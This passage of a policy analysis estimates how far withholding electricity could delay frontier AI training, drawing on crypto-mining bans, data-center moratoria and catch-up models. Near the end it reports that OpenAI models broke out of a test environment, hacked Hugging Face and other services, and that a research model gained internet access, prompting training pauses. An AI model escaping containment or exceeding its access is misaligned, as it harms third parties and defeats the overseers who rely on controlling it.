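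High prices should eventually lead manufacturers to expand. Bloom Energy, which makes fuel cells, planned to double its output to 2 GW a year by the end of 2026, and Boom hopes to produce 4 GW a year by 2030. For now, developers' plans for gas power are far ahead of their orders. Martos found that more than half of the gas capacity planned for data centers had no named manufacturer.

### Who withholds the power

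A single utility can't keep much power from developers for long, because they can build in another utility's territory, divide their work among several regions or install generators, as Vantage did. After AEP Ohio stopped accepting new data centers in 2023, Meta and EdgeConneX chose to build gas plants with a combined 736 MW near Columbus, partly because the utility couldn't keep up with demand. A refusal by a whole region such as PJM would be harder to avoid, since a developer that had already bought land there might lose two years by starting again elsewhere. r is plausibly 80 to 100 percent, and lowest for the largest regions and in the first year or two.

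If every grid operator in the country refused, developers would depend mainly on their own generators. Haubert's forecast suggests that these would cover 36 percent of new demand even without a ban. A ban would make developers want more, but manufacturers might not be able to supply them. Thomas's most optimistic case has 10 GW coming online in 2027. If developers kept up that pace in 2028 and 2029, they would add 20 GW, enough to reliably serve about 15 GW of demand. A freeze on the American fleet would withhold 22 to 60 GW over those two years, so the new plants would replace between a quarter and two-thirds of the withheld power. Allowing for foreign sites, r is plausibly 30 to 70 percent. It is a little over 40 percent if on-site plants supply the 36 percent in the forecast and foreign sites add 7 percentage points.

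If the state also controlled fuel and permits, r would fall much further. S&P Global finds that more than 80 percent of announced on-site generation depends on natural gas. If a state cut off the gas, less than a fifth of the 36 percent would remain, or about 7 percent of the withheld power. Foreign sites could replace roughly the same amount. r would plausibly be 5 to 15 percent, or less if the state also stopped developers from sending chips abroad.

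| Who withholds | Remaining sources | Plausible r | Power lost if the example run gets no grid power |
|---|---|---|---|
| One utility or region | other regions, on-site plants, foreign sites | 80 to 100% | 0 to 1.4 GW |
| Every grid in the country | on-site plants, foreign sites | 30 to 70% | 2.0 to 4.8 GW |
| A state that also controls fuel and permits | plants that don't burn gas, foreign sites | 5 to 15% | 5.8 to 6.5 GW |

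These ranges are judgments based on little evidence. The last two rows cover the whole industry, so a single developer could do better. Only the last row reaches the 5.8 GW that a freeze requires.

In the United States, no single authority has all of that control, and permits alone give a state only weak control. Texas paused approvals of gas plants for data centers for two months in 2026, then approved about 5 GW within days. Data centers there now have permits for about 26 GW. Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect, wants to pause all new data center permits but has said she can't stop projects that already have them. If the 26 GW of plants are built, a later ban on new permits would leave them running unless the state could also cut off their gas.

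Developers may also build without a permit. xAI ran more than 30 turbines in Memphis for over a year before it received a permit in July 2025, according to E&E News' *Musk faces another lawsuit over data center power*. It also ran turbines in Southaven before Mississippi approved its plant there, as Wittenberg (2026) reports in *xAI gets air permit for unauthorized gas turbines*. A federal court refused to dismiss the lawsuit against xAI in October 2026, according to *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*, a page by Earthjustice, whose lawyers represent the group suing xAI. By then, the turbines had supplied power for months. A permit requirement reduces r only if officials enforce it before the plant starts running.

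Permits have been a bigger obstacle elsewhere. Nebius has struggled to get an air permit for a 400 MW gas plant at the New Jersey site, and most of the computing it promised Microsoft depends on that plant. Equipment shortages make such delays worse, because a developer that loses one site can't quickly buy generators for another.

If developers replaced about 40 percent of the withheld power (r), an attempt to freeze the American fleet would only roughly halve its growth. Private AI power would rise from between 27 and 38 GW at the start of 2028 to between 36 and 62 GW two years later. To restore the freeze at the same r, the state would have to withhold about 37 GW if the fleet would otherwise grow 35 percent a year, including about 15 GW from sites already working. If the fleet would otherwise grow 60 percent a year, the state would have to withhold 100 GW, slightly more than all American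 AI data centers would otherwise use.

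## What happened when states refused or cut power to computing

Several governments have cut or refused power to computing since 2019. None was trying to hold back AI training, but these cases give some idea of how quickly operators can move their computing, hide it or bring it back. Forecasts and announced power plants suggest how much withheld power AI developers might replace, but they can't show what companies do after a government refuses them.

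### China's ban on cryptocurrency mining

China's crackdown on Bitcoin mining in 2021 is the largest of these cases. Bitcoin miners run specialized machines that guess the answer to a mathematical puzzle, and the first to find it earns bitcoin. The hash rate, the number of guesses per second, measures the miners' combined computing power. China had a little under half of the world's hash rate in spring 2021. The central government called for a crackdown in May, and the provinces enforced it over the next few weeks. Sichuan, where miners used cheap hydroelectric power, ordered power companies to stop supplying miners.

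The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance (CCAF) later estimated that Bitcoin used about 89 TWh worldwide that year, an average of 10 GW. China's share would be 4 to 5 GW, close to the low end of EPRI's forecast for the largest AI training run in 2030.

The world's hash rate fell by about half between mid-May and early July, then passed its old peak roughly six months later. Some of the recovery came from machines that Chinese miners had shipped abroad and some from new machines, but the total doesn't show how much came from each. Miners outside China had a strong reason to expand, because the network pays out about the same number of coins each day however many machines compete for them. When half the machines stopped, the rest each earned roughly twice as many coins.

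CCAF uses records from mining pools, which are groups of miners who combine their work and share the income, to estimate where mining takes place. In these data, China's share fell to zero in July and August. Forkast, a cryptocurrency news site, reports that China reappeared in September with 30.47 exahashes (billion billion guesses) per second, although the government had just extended its crackdown into a blanket ban. By January 2022, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Bitcoin mining* (2022), the United States led with 37.84 percent of the world's hash rate. China was second with 21.11 percent, nearly half its share before the crackdown. If Chinese machines were about as efficient as the world average, this covert mining used around 2 GW.

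Miners could hardly have restarted 2 GW of machines in one month. The South China Morning Post's *China may have massive underground bitcoin mining operations despite ban last year* has a better explanation, that they used overseas proxies to hide their location until they thought it was safe. The reported fall to zero was therefore partly false. But the world total, which doesn't depend on where miners claim to be, fell by at least as much as China's whole share, so nearly all Chinese miners must have stopped for a time. Many probably restarted in July and August, while the location data still showed none in China.

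Covert Bitcoin miners in China avoided detection by changing how they got their electricity. CryptoSlate's *China makes a comeback in the Bitcoin mining scene* reports CCAF's view that much of the covert mining used off-grid power and many small, scattered sites. China's state-owned grid companies could refuse to supply a large mine, but that did little to stop a miner who bought power directly from a small hydroelectric plant.

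Part of the later American lead in bitcoin mining would have come about even without China's ban. The Block's *Data supports notion that China's bitcoin mining dominance faded* shows from earlier CCAF data that China's share was already falling steadily between April 2020 and April 2021, while North American mining grew.

### Kazakhstan's power shortage

Many Chinese miners moved to neighboring Kazakhstan, which had cheap electricity and few rules. Kazakhstan's share of the world's hash rate rose from 8.8 percent in June 2021 to 18.1 percent within months, according to Fortune (2021). At the world average for power use per unit of hash rate, that share would draw about 1.8 GW. *It’s a mess* (2022), an account of the Kazakh boom, reports a similar figure for the growth in peak demand on the grid, which rose by roughly 1.5 GW in the first three quarters of 2021. The energy ministry blamed miners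 for the increase. Blackouts became more frequent, and in October the government announced that it would cut off the miners' power.

In November, Fortune reported that Didar Bekbau of the mining company Xive said some miners were moving again, to countries such as Russia and the United States, because Kazakhstan's power supply was unreliable.

In January 2022 Kazakhstan's government began charging miners an extra 1 tenge, or about 0.2 cents, per kilowatt-hour. The Block's *Following energy shortage, Kazakhstan is reining in 2021's stampede of crypto miners* describes a site run by Enegix that advertised 180 MW. At full power, the site would have paid about $3.6 million a year in extra charges. The official register listed 53 companies that were mining and 82 more that wanted to start, so a charge of this size does not seem to have deterred many.

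The sharpest fall that month came from an internet shutdown rather than a power cut. During violent protests on January 5, the largest telecom provider cut off access, apparently on the president's orders. Fortune (2022) reports that 12 percent of the world's hash rate disappeared within hours, because miners can't earn anything without a connection to the Bitcoin network. An AI developer would be less exposed, because a training run on a single site could continue without the internet. A run split across several sites could not, and in either case the developer would lose contact with its customers.

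The national grid operator later canceled all planned supply to miners from January 24 to January 31, according to a memo seen by CoinDesk (*Kazakh Crypto Miners Cut Off From Electricity Supply Until End of January*, 2022). A major transmission line also failed that week, and many miners were already short of power. The case shows that a grid operator can cut off a whole industry at a few days' notice, but the data are too poor to measure how much computing the cut removed.

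### Refused connections in Dublin and Singapore

Ireland and Singapore let existing data centers keep their power and restricted new ones. Irish data centers increased their electricity use by 460 percent in a decade, according to the law firm Philip Lee, and now account for about 22 percent of the country's consumption. Around Dublin and in neighboring County Meath, they use about half of the electricity. In November 2021, the energy regulator told grid operators to offer a data center a connection only if it was consistent with the needs of the electricity system. The regulator said it did not want a moratorium, but William Fry, another law firm, calls the result a de facto moratorium because the conditions were so hard to meet.

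Data centers in Ireland still increased their electricity use, from about 4 TWh in 2021 (an average of roughly 0.46 GW) to 7 TWh in 2024 (0.8 GW), according to the country's Central Statistics Office. The increase came largely from companies filling sites that already had connection agreements. Annual growth slowed from about 31 percent in 2022 to 10 percent in 2024, possibly because the restrictions took effect as the older agreements ran out. There appears to be no public total for the connections Ireland refused, or for how much of that capacity developers built in other countries.

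The regulator replaced its direction in December 2025, four years after issuing it. DLA Piper's *New Irish Large Energy Users Connection Policy* (2026) sets out the new terms for sites seeking to draw more than 10 megavolt-amperes, or roughly 10 MW. The grid operator considers whether the location has enough capacity. The developer has to provide new generation at or near the site that can run on demand, along with new renewable generation equal to at least 80 percent of the site's annual use. If wind farms average 30 percent of their rated output, a site drawing a steady 100 MW needs about 270 MW of new wind capacity in addition to its on-demand plant. Developers therefore have to build much of the power supply that they might have built for themselves if refused a connection.

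In 2019, Singapore's government told the industry that it was pausing the growth of data centers because of their demands on land, water and energy. The city had over 70 of them with 1.4 GW of capacity, according to Capacity Media's *Singapore to free up 300MW for data centres*. Some projects continued, including a 78 MW data center that the operator AirTrunk opened in December 2020, presumably with approvals from before the pause.

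The government reopened applications in 2022, but only for small sites. W.Media's *Singapore Data Centre Moratorium Lifted; What next?* describes a pilot for up to three projects of 10 to 30 MW each. In July 2023 the government allotted 80 MW to four applicants, increasing existing capacity by 6 percent. In December 2025 it opened a second round, which Morgan Lewis' *Singapore Announces Data Center Capacity Allocation Call* (2026) describes as offering at least 200 MW to operators with very efficient and sustainable designs. If one company won all 200 MW, its site would be about a fifth of the size of today's largest AI data centers.

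During the pause, GDS, a Chinese operator that was also among the four winners in Singapore, expanded just across the border. According to Mingtiandi, a property news site, it started a 54 MW site in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, and a 28 MW site on the nearby Indonesian island of Batam. It was also helping to develop another 168 MW in Johor. These plans total 250 MW, about three times what Singapore awarded the four winners combined. GDS might have built some of this capacity without the pause, since land and power cost less in Johor. But customers in Singapore could use it with almost no extra network delay, which made the restriction easy to avoid.

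### The pause in Texas

The largest American case began on August 3, 2026, when Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center seeking a connection to the ERCOT grid. The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026) says no project may advance until the audit is complete, and projects that fail its requirements will be denied a connection. The audit covers power and water use, tax breaks, ownership, and effects on neighbors, but not what the chips will compute.

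Large customers had asked ERCOT for 474 GW, more than five times the state's record demand, and Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026) attributes about 90 percent of this to data centers. Much of this demand will never exist, so a better guide is the estimate in KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) that the order could delay about 300 large data centers. ERCOT postponed Batch Zero, a study that was to decide how much power the grid could give each project in the first group. Walton (2026), in *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*, reports that the study will now miss its target of April 9, 2027.

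The order left several ways around it. It did not cover areas outside the ERCOT grid, such as El Paso. It also exempted sites with their own power, according to Jacobs in *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects*, and did not cover sites of 25 to 75 MW, according to KERA News. The law firm Pillsbury writes that the state's utility commission let ERCOT keep processing applications during the audit, as long as it did not give final approval. The order also turned attention to on-site power. Lahoti and Suazo (2026) write in *Texas Data Center Review Delays Batch Zero* that developers increasingly have to consider how much grid power a project will need, as well as whether it can connect.

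Abbott partly closed the exemption for self-powered sites on September 21, when he told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centers. Gas plants need air permits, so the order also affected developers who did not need the grid. Environmental groups then found that the agency's automated system was still approving some construction permits, and the agency had to shut it down and ask for paper applications.

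La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* reports that Texas regulators restarted their data center permit reviews in November, after the governor's office said ERCOT had finished gathering information on community impacts. One of the first permits went to SpaceX for a $24 billion project in Starbase, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. At Epoch AI's typical cost per gigawatt, $24 billion would pay for about 0.8 GW of data center capacity.

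In early December, the pause on grid approvals was still in place after four months, and ERCOT was due to report its findings on December 10. The pause had probably withheld very little electricity by then, because the projects it delayed were still at least a year from operating. It was more effective at getting information from companies. Only 28 of 377 companies had answered an earlier survey about their water and power use, but ERCOT received responses for 93 percent of 465 projects once grid connection depended on responding.

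Abbott lost the November election to Hinojosa, who had promised to keep her own pause in place until the legislature passes new protections. *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (Bickerton, 2026) cites an estimate that Texas has a quarter of the country's planned AI construction. How much of that a moratorium would stop depends on which projects it covers. *What a Bluer Texas Means for Energy and Data Centers* (Zeitlin) quotes the research firm Modo Energy, which counts 25 GW of projects under construction, 4.6 GW with permits, and 90 GW at an earlier stage. If Hinojosa exempts projects with permits, as she has suggested, nearly 30 GW can proceed, and a Modo analyst thinks chip supply would then be a greater worry than the moratorium.

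Hinojosa takes office on January 19, and the legislature's session runs until May 2027, so her pause could end after about four months. A bill filed in November with support from a majority of the state senate would set rules for cooling, water reporting, grid connections and tax breaks from September 2027, according to Energy News Beat's *Hinojosa Wants a Moratorium on New Data-Center Permits*.

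### Moratorium proposals in other states and Congress

Support for data centers has also weakened outside Texas. Bernard (2026), in *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*, reviewed 473 data center bills from 2026 legislatures and found that 11 percent offered new or larger incentives, down from 32 percent in his previous review. Reason's *New York Becomes the First State To Ban New Data Centers* (2026) counted 15 states considering bans in July. Maine's legislature had passed a ban in April, but the governor vetoed it. Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the world's densest cluster of data centers, voted in September to pause new applications.

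New York's one-year pause on environmental permits covers sites that use more than 50 MW. WXXI News' *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium* (2026) identifies a 500 MW data center in Genesee County as one project the pause would probably stop. The state had only six data centers in planning in February, so developers can avoid New York without giving up much. Tech:NYC, which represents Meta and Google, warned that companies would invest elsewhere, though it is too early to know whether they have. The legislature passed a stricter bill that would lower the threshold to 20 MW. Dalban's *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* (2026) reports that the bill was on its way to Governor Kathy Hochul in early December. She has until the end of the year to sign it, veto it or ask for changes.

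The federal bill from Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez also sets its threshold at 20 MW. According to Mother Jones' *Bernie Sanders and AOC are pushing a moratorium on data center construction* (2026), it would ban exports of computing hardware, including chips, to any country without similar laws. No state can impose such a ban. It would prevent developers refused at home from shipping their chips to a foreign site, as Chinese miners did with their machines. The moratorium would end only once laws covered AI's effects on workers, privacy, the environment and "the future of humanity."

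The bill has little chance of passing. Most lawmakers in both parties reject a moratorium, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawmakers push a bill to impose an AI data center moratorium* (2026), and opponents such as Senator John Fetterman argue that it would give China the lead in AI. *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill* (Siegel and Portuondo, 2026) reports that a House committee was not considering a moratorium when it prepared its own legislation on data centers and energy in July. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez will have to reintroduce the bill if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January.

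### How far the comparison with AI training holds

| Case | Power affected | Length of the restriction | What operators did |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 4 to 5 GW | no end date | moved abroad, and restarted about 2 GW covertly |
| Kazakhstan | 1 to 2 GW | 8 days for the planned full cut | some had already left |
| Ireland | no public total | 4 years | added about 0.3 GW, largely at sites with existing agreements |
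| Singapore | no public total | about 3 years, then small quotas | built in Malaysia and Indonesia |
| Texas | about 300 large sites | 4 months by early December 2026 | too early to tell |
| New York | at least 0.5 GW | 1 year planned | too early to tell |

Even China's ban affected only about a fifth as much power as a freeze on American AI would withhold, which is 22 GW at the lowest estimate. Miners could find 4 or 5 GW of spare power and warehouse space around the world within six months, but AI developers might not be able to find several times as much.

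Bitcoin machines are also much easier to move than frontier training chips. Each one works independently and needs only a slow internet connection, so a miner can put a few hundred in a shed beside a power plant. If the power fails, the miner loses some income but no earlier work. An owner who moved frontier training chips would need another building with the right cooling, networks and electrical equipment. The sites Epoch AI tracked took between one and 3.6 years to reach 1 GW from the start of construction, so a developer that had to build a replacement would probably take longer to recover than the miners' six months. A developer that could rent a finished site from a rival might recover faster than the miners did.

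A frontier training run would also be harder to hide than mining. If covert miners in China had used sites of 1.5 MW each, they would have needed more than 1,300 of them to reach 2 GW. Mining can be spread across sites of that size, but a frontier run split among them would need very fast connections, and satellite images would reveal a single large site. Small experiments would be easier to hide, since one 1.5 MW site could supply enough power for the typical new training method that Barnett projects for 2028. A country that could stop every large run might still not stop much of the research behind future models.

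AI developers can pay far more for power than miners, who go where electricity is cheapest because it is their main running cost. The Irish and Texan rules both favor companies that bring their own supply, so rich developers can meet them more easily than poor ones.

These cases are limited evidence of how long a state could withhold power to stall AI, because the governments had other aims. Ireland and Singapore wanted to protect their grids and climate targets, and they let data centers back in on terms that served those aims. A state that wanted to stall AI would have no reason to offer such terms, or to exempt sites with their own generators. It could keep refusing for more than four years if it had the political support. But developers would have more reason to resist, since they could not win approval by building wind farms or saving water.

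## How long the power would have to be withheld

Ireland restricted new data center connections for four years and Singapore for about three. A state that wanted to stall AI might have to withhold power for as long or longer, because refusing new connections takes about two years to reduce anyone's electricity supply, and developers keep making some progress during the refusal.

### The lag before a refusal takes effect

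A state that refuses new connections usually spares sites already under construction, including the five largest planned sites that Epoch AI tracks. If the state began refusing in December 2026, these sites could keep adding power until 2027 or 2028. Projects that had not broken ground by then would normally have opened about two years later, so developers would first notice a serious loss around the end of 2028. The fastest builders, who can reach 1 GW in a year, would notice it at the end of 2027, and the slowest in mid-2030.

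Refusing connections now would freeze power at its level two years from now. At the growth rates used in the worked example, the leading run's power grows nearly sevenfold in two years, and the American fleet would have 37 to 61 GW by the start of 2029. To freeze power at its level at the start of 2028, as in the example, a state would have had to start refusing connections around the start of 2026.

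A state could shorten the lag by refusing to power nearly finished sites. Epoch AI tracks construction, not grid contracts, so its ranking does not show how many sites still need a utility's final consent. Breaking signed agreements would also invite lawsuits from companies that had spent billions of dollars relying on them. Ireland honored its existing agreements, which is largely why its data centers kept growing during the restrictions.

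Cutting the power stops a site at once if it has no generators of its own, but enforcing a cutoff across a whole country takes longer. China's crackdown on Bitcoin mining took about seven weeks to halve the world's hash rate. A state could also freeze supply immediately, without switching anything off, by capping each site at the power it draws today.

The shortage also ends later than the ban. If developers stop building when a state refuses to connect them, they need about two years to open new sites after the ban ends. A three-year ban then causes a three-year shortage that starts and ends about two years after the ban does. If developers finish the buildings anyway and wait for a connection, the shortage ends soon after the ban, and lasts only about one year.

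### From years of denial to years of delay

Suppose that developers normally make one year of progress each year, and that while the state withholds power they make only a fraction f of that. After T years they have made fT years of progress, which leaves them behind by:

Delay = T − fT = (1 − f) × T

The worked example uses two values of f for a freeze, 0.62 and 0.33, which give delays of about 9 and 16 months after two years. The time a state has to withhold power equals the delay it wants divided by (1 − f).

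| What the state does | Pace kept (f) | Time needed for a one-year delay | Time needed for a two-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops progress | 0 | 1 year | 2 years |
| Freezes power, methods depend on compute | 0.33 | 1.5 years | 3 years |
| Freezes power, methods improve regardless | 0.62 | 2.6 years | 5.3 years |
| Halves growth, methods depend on compute | 0.67 | 3 years | 6.1 years |
| Halves growth, methods improve regardless | 0.81 | 5.3 years | 10.5 years |

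These times run from the day developers lose the power. If the state relies on refusing connections and developers keep building while they wait, the ban has to last about two years longer. A one-year delay would then require a ban of 3.5 to 4.6 years, roughly an American presidential term.

The fraction f would change over time. If methods depend on compute, f would fall to 0.33 only gradually, so a one-year delay would take about 1.9 years of withholding instead of 1.5. Replacement power would raise f. If developers replace about 40 percent of what they lose, an attempted freeze only halves growth, and two years of it delays them by roughly 5 to 8 months. Withholding power for longer also gives manufacturers more time to deliver generators, so f may well rise again in later years.

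### How a long slowdown accumulates

If the state sets no end date, distant milestones suffer more than near ones. A milestone that developers would normally reach in d years takes them d ÷ f years instead:

Delay to the milestone = d ÷ f − d

If f is 0.33, a model that was one year away arrives two years late, and one that was two years away arrives four years late. If f is 0.62, the delays are about 7 and 15 months.

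The forecast by Whitfill and colleagues, based on OpenAI's spending plans, shows the same pattern. In it, the slowdown after about 2028 delays a one-week time horizon by two years and a one-month horizon by four, or by seven if the systems must succeed 80 percent of the time. Models can handle only shorter tasks at that reliability, so more of the progress toward a one-month horizon happens at the slower pace.

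OpenAI's compute still grows throughout this forecast, so a freeze that began at the same time and lasted as long would cause longer delays. But the estimates could be too high, because they extend a trend from 2019 to 2025 in which time horizons doubled every seven months. If horizons now double faster, developers will pass more of these milestones before any slowdown begins.

### Catching up after release

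Developers may recover some of the delay once the power returns. In the worked example, a two-year freeze leaves the leading run with 1 GW instead of 6.8 GW, a shortfall equal to about nine months of normal progress. A developer with buildings, chips and grid connections ready could recover those nine months with its first full-sized run. That would erase the whole delay if methods had kept improving regardless of compute. If methods depend on compute, about seven months of the 16-month delay would remain, because the developer would not have done the experiments that lead to better methods.

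This readiness would cost about $174 billion for 5.8 GW of idle buildings and chips, at Epoch AI's typical cost of $30 billion per gigawatt. Chips bought at the start of the freeze would be only about half as efficient as new ones by the end, so a developer would do better to finish the buildings and order chips to arrive when the power returns. It would need to know that date, though, and chip makers may not be able to fill everyone's orders at once. The state could make catching up harder by keeping the date uncertain. A developer that had prepared nothing would resume growing from where it stopped and might never recover the lost time. Preparing data and designing experiments would be much cheaper than building idle capacity, since neither needs much power.

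In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models the case more favorable to a developer, in which its stock of working chips keeps growing while it pauses research. He assumes that compute doubles every six months and that quadrupling compute doubles the speed of research, so after a 12-month pause the developer works twice as fast as when it stopped. In his scenario, progress that normally takes 18 months then takes about 11, and the developer finishes only about five months late. A power freeze would prevent this catch-up unless the developer had stockpiled chips, so five months is a low estimate of the lasting delay from a year's complete halt.

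If the state withheld the power to gain time to pass laws or study the risks, it has had that time even if developers catch up quickly afterward. Fast catch-up does undo much of the gain if the state wanted a lasting lead for its own project.

OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026 and then resumed, though neither pause was related to power. In July its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it secured its research systems. Smaller-scale training and customer services continued. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company's new security standards caused "great cost and delays to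 frontier research", but gives no figures. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company held back its largest reinforcement learning run for longer and restarted it on August 28.

OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again in September, after a research model gained limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training restarted on October 1.

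OpenAI kept its chips, electricity and income during both pauses and decided for itself when to resume, so it could recover much more easily than a developer without electricity. Even so, it continued to need extra compute for its expanded monitoring, which OpenAI estimates adds roughly 20 percent to the inference compute of the monitored work.

### What a long denial costs the state

A freeze on the American fleet would withhold 22 to 60 GW over two years. At $30 billion per gigawatt, companies would have spent $660 billion to $1.8 trillion on data centers to use that power. At the price Microsoft agreed to pay Nebius for AI computing, those data centers would have earned $255 billion to $700 billion a year. Federal, state and local governments would lose the taxes on that spending and income, although many states' tax breaks for data centers would reduce the loss. These sums are probably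 too high, because chip shortages, limited power or a lack of money might have prevented some construction anyway. Other businesses could also use some of the electricity.

Stopping progress would cost more, because the state would have to shut down 17 to 37 GW of working sites. Their buildings and chips would have cost roughly $500 billion to $1.1 trillion, and the owners would still have to repay the loans that helped fund them. Utilities would also be left with power plants and lines built for customers who no longer bought electricity. Unless the data centers' contracts covered those costs, households and other businesses might have to pay them.

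Political support would probably last longer for a refusal than for a shutdown. Many voters already oppose new data centers because of the effect on electricity bills, and a refusal takes nothing away from people who use AI now. A shutdown would interrupt services that businesses and individuals rely on. If OpenAI and Anthropic go ahead with their planned share sales, ordinary investors will also lose money and have a reason to oppose the policy. A ban that lasts four years will span at least one presidential election, and developers who expect the next government to lift it will keep their sites and staff ready.

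### How long foreign developers would take to catch up

The state also has to consider rivals whose power supply it doesn't control. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from a group that forecasts AI progress, estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months and that China would need about a year to catch up if American developers halted, because much of its progress comes from training on the output of American models and using methods discovered in America. The group concludes that the United States could slow down on its own for "at most a year or so" without losing its lead.

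Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, turns this judgment into a model. A follower advances through its own research and by copying the leader, which Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap each month, so it slows down as the follower gets closer. If the follower's own research proceeds at a constant speed, the time it needs to catch a halted leader is:

Catch-up time = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ

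Here δ is the fraction of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and u is the ratio of the follower's progress from diffusion to its progress from its own research when the leader halts. Gan starts with a follower that is six months behind and needs 12 months to catch up, and calculates how much copying this implies. With constant speeds, u has to be about 3.9, so the follower gets 80 percent of its progress from diffusion. It closes about 69 percent of the gap in the first six months after the leader halts and the rest in the next six. In the fuller model, where research speeds up over time, the share of progress from diffusion is 81 percent.

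The 12-month figure is therefore an assumption taken from the AI Futures Project, and the 81 percent follows from it. Nobody has measured how much of China's progress comes from copying. A follower that kept pace through its own research alone would catch up in six months. If it also had as much computing power as the leader, it would need 4.4 months.

Gan's baseline probably makes the follower too weak. It assumes that the follower's own research is only as fast as the leader's would be with 1.7 percent of the leader's compute. China has a fifth of America's computing power in the dataset of AI supercomputers, which probably undercounts China. Under Gan's assumptions, a follower with a fifth of the leader's compute would catch up in roughly seven and a half months.

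These times assume that the leader halts completely, but a power freeze would only slow it. In the version of the model with constant speeds, the leader never loses its lead if it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research. For a follower that gets 80 percent of its progress from diffusion, that threshold is about 20 percent of the leader's normal pace. A freeze that left American developers at 33 or 62 percent of their normal pace would keep them ahead, but after two years their lead would have shrunk to about 19 or 54 percent of its original size, respectively. If the follower instead matched the leader's normal pace without copying, it would overtake them after nine months at 33 percent or 16 months at 62 percent.

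Withholding computing power at home could also speed up foreign research. If American developers can't use new chips, manufacturers will look for customers elsewhere, and the government would need export controls to keep those chips from rivals. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the question, calls compute the most important ingredient of frontier AI and warns democracies against giving up their lead in it.

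The AI Futures Project thinks a slowdown might reduce the American lead by less than this. China might slow down too, out of concern for safety, and weaker American models would give Chinese companies less to copy. American companies also can't yet protect their models from theft by foreign governments. If they improved their security during the slowdown, the United States might end up with a larger lead in the most capable systems.

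Temporary withholding may have little lasting effect in a country whose developers are behind. In the constant-speed model, a follower that loses ground to the leader recovers about 80 percent of it within a year of returning to normal. The follower needs enough power to train on what it copies, so it would recover more slowly if the state restored the supply gradually.

### If the power goes to a public project

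A state that gives the withheld power to its own project is less likely to fall behind foreign rivals, because the country still has a developer working at full speed. It can withhold power from private companies for more than a year without losing its place at the frontier, as long as the project uses the electricity well. The country would also lose less investment, but taxpayers would have to fund the project. At Epoch AI's figure for typical costs, a site for the example's 6.8 GW run would require about $200 billion.

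The project gains (1 − f) years on private developers for every year they go without power. If it starts one year behind and progresses at their normal pace, it catches up after 1.5 to 2.6 years of a freeze. If it must first spend two years building its own sites while private developers keep growing, it catches up 3.5 to 4.6 years after the decision, or later if it falls further behind during construction. Taking over existing private sites would remove most of the construction time but would require the state to shut off the companies using them.

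Once the project was ahead, private developers would be the followers. If they could copy it as easily as Gan's follower copies the leader, they would recover most of the ground lost to the freeze within about a year of getting their power back. To keep a larger lead, the state would have to either prevent them from copying or continue withholding power.
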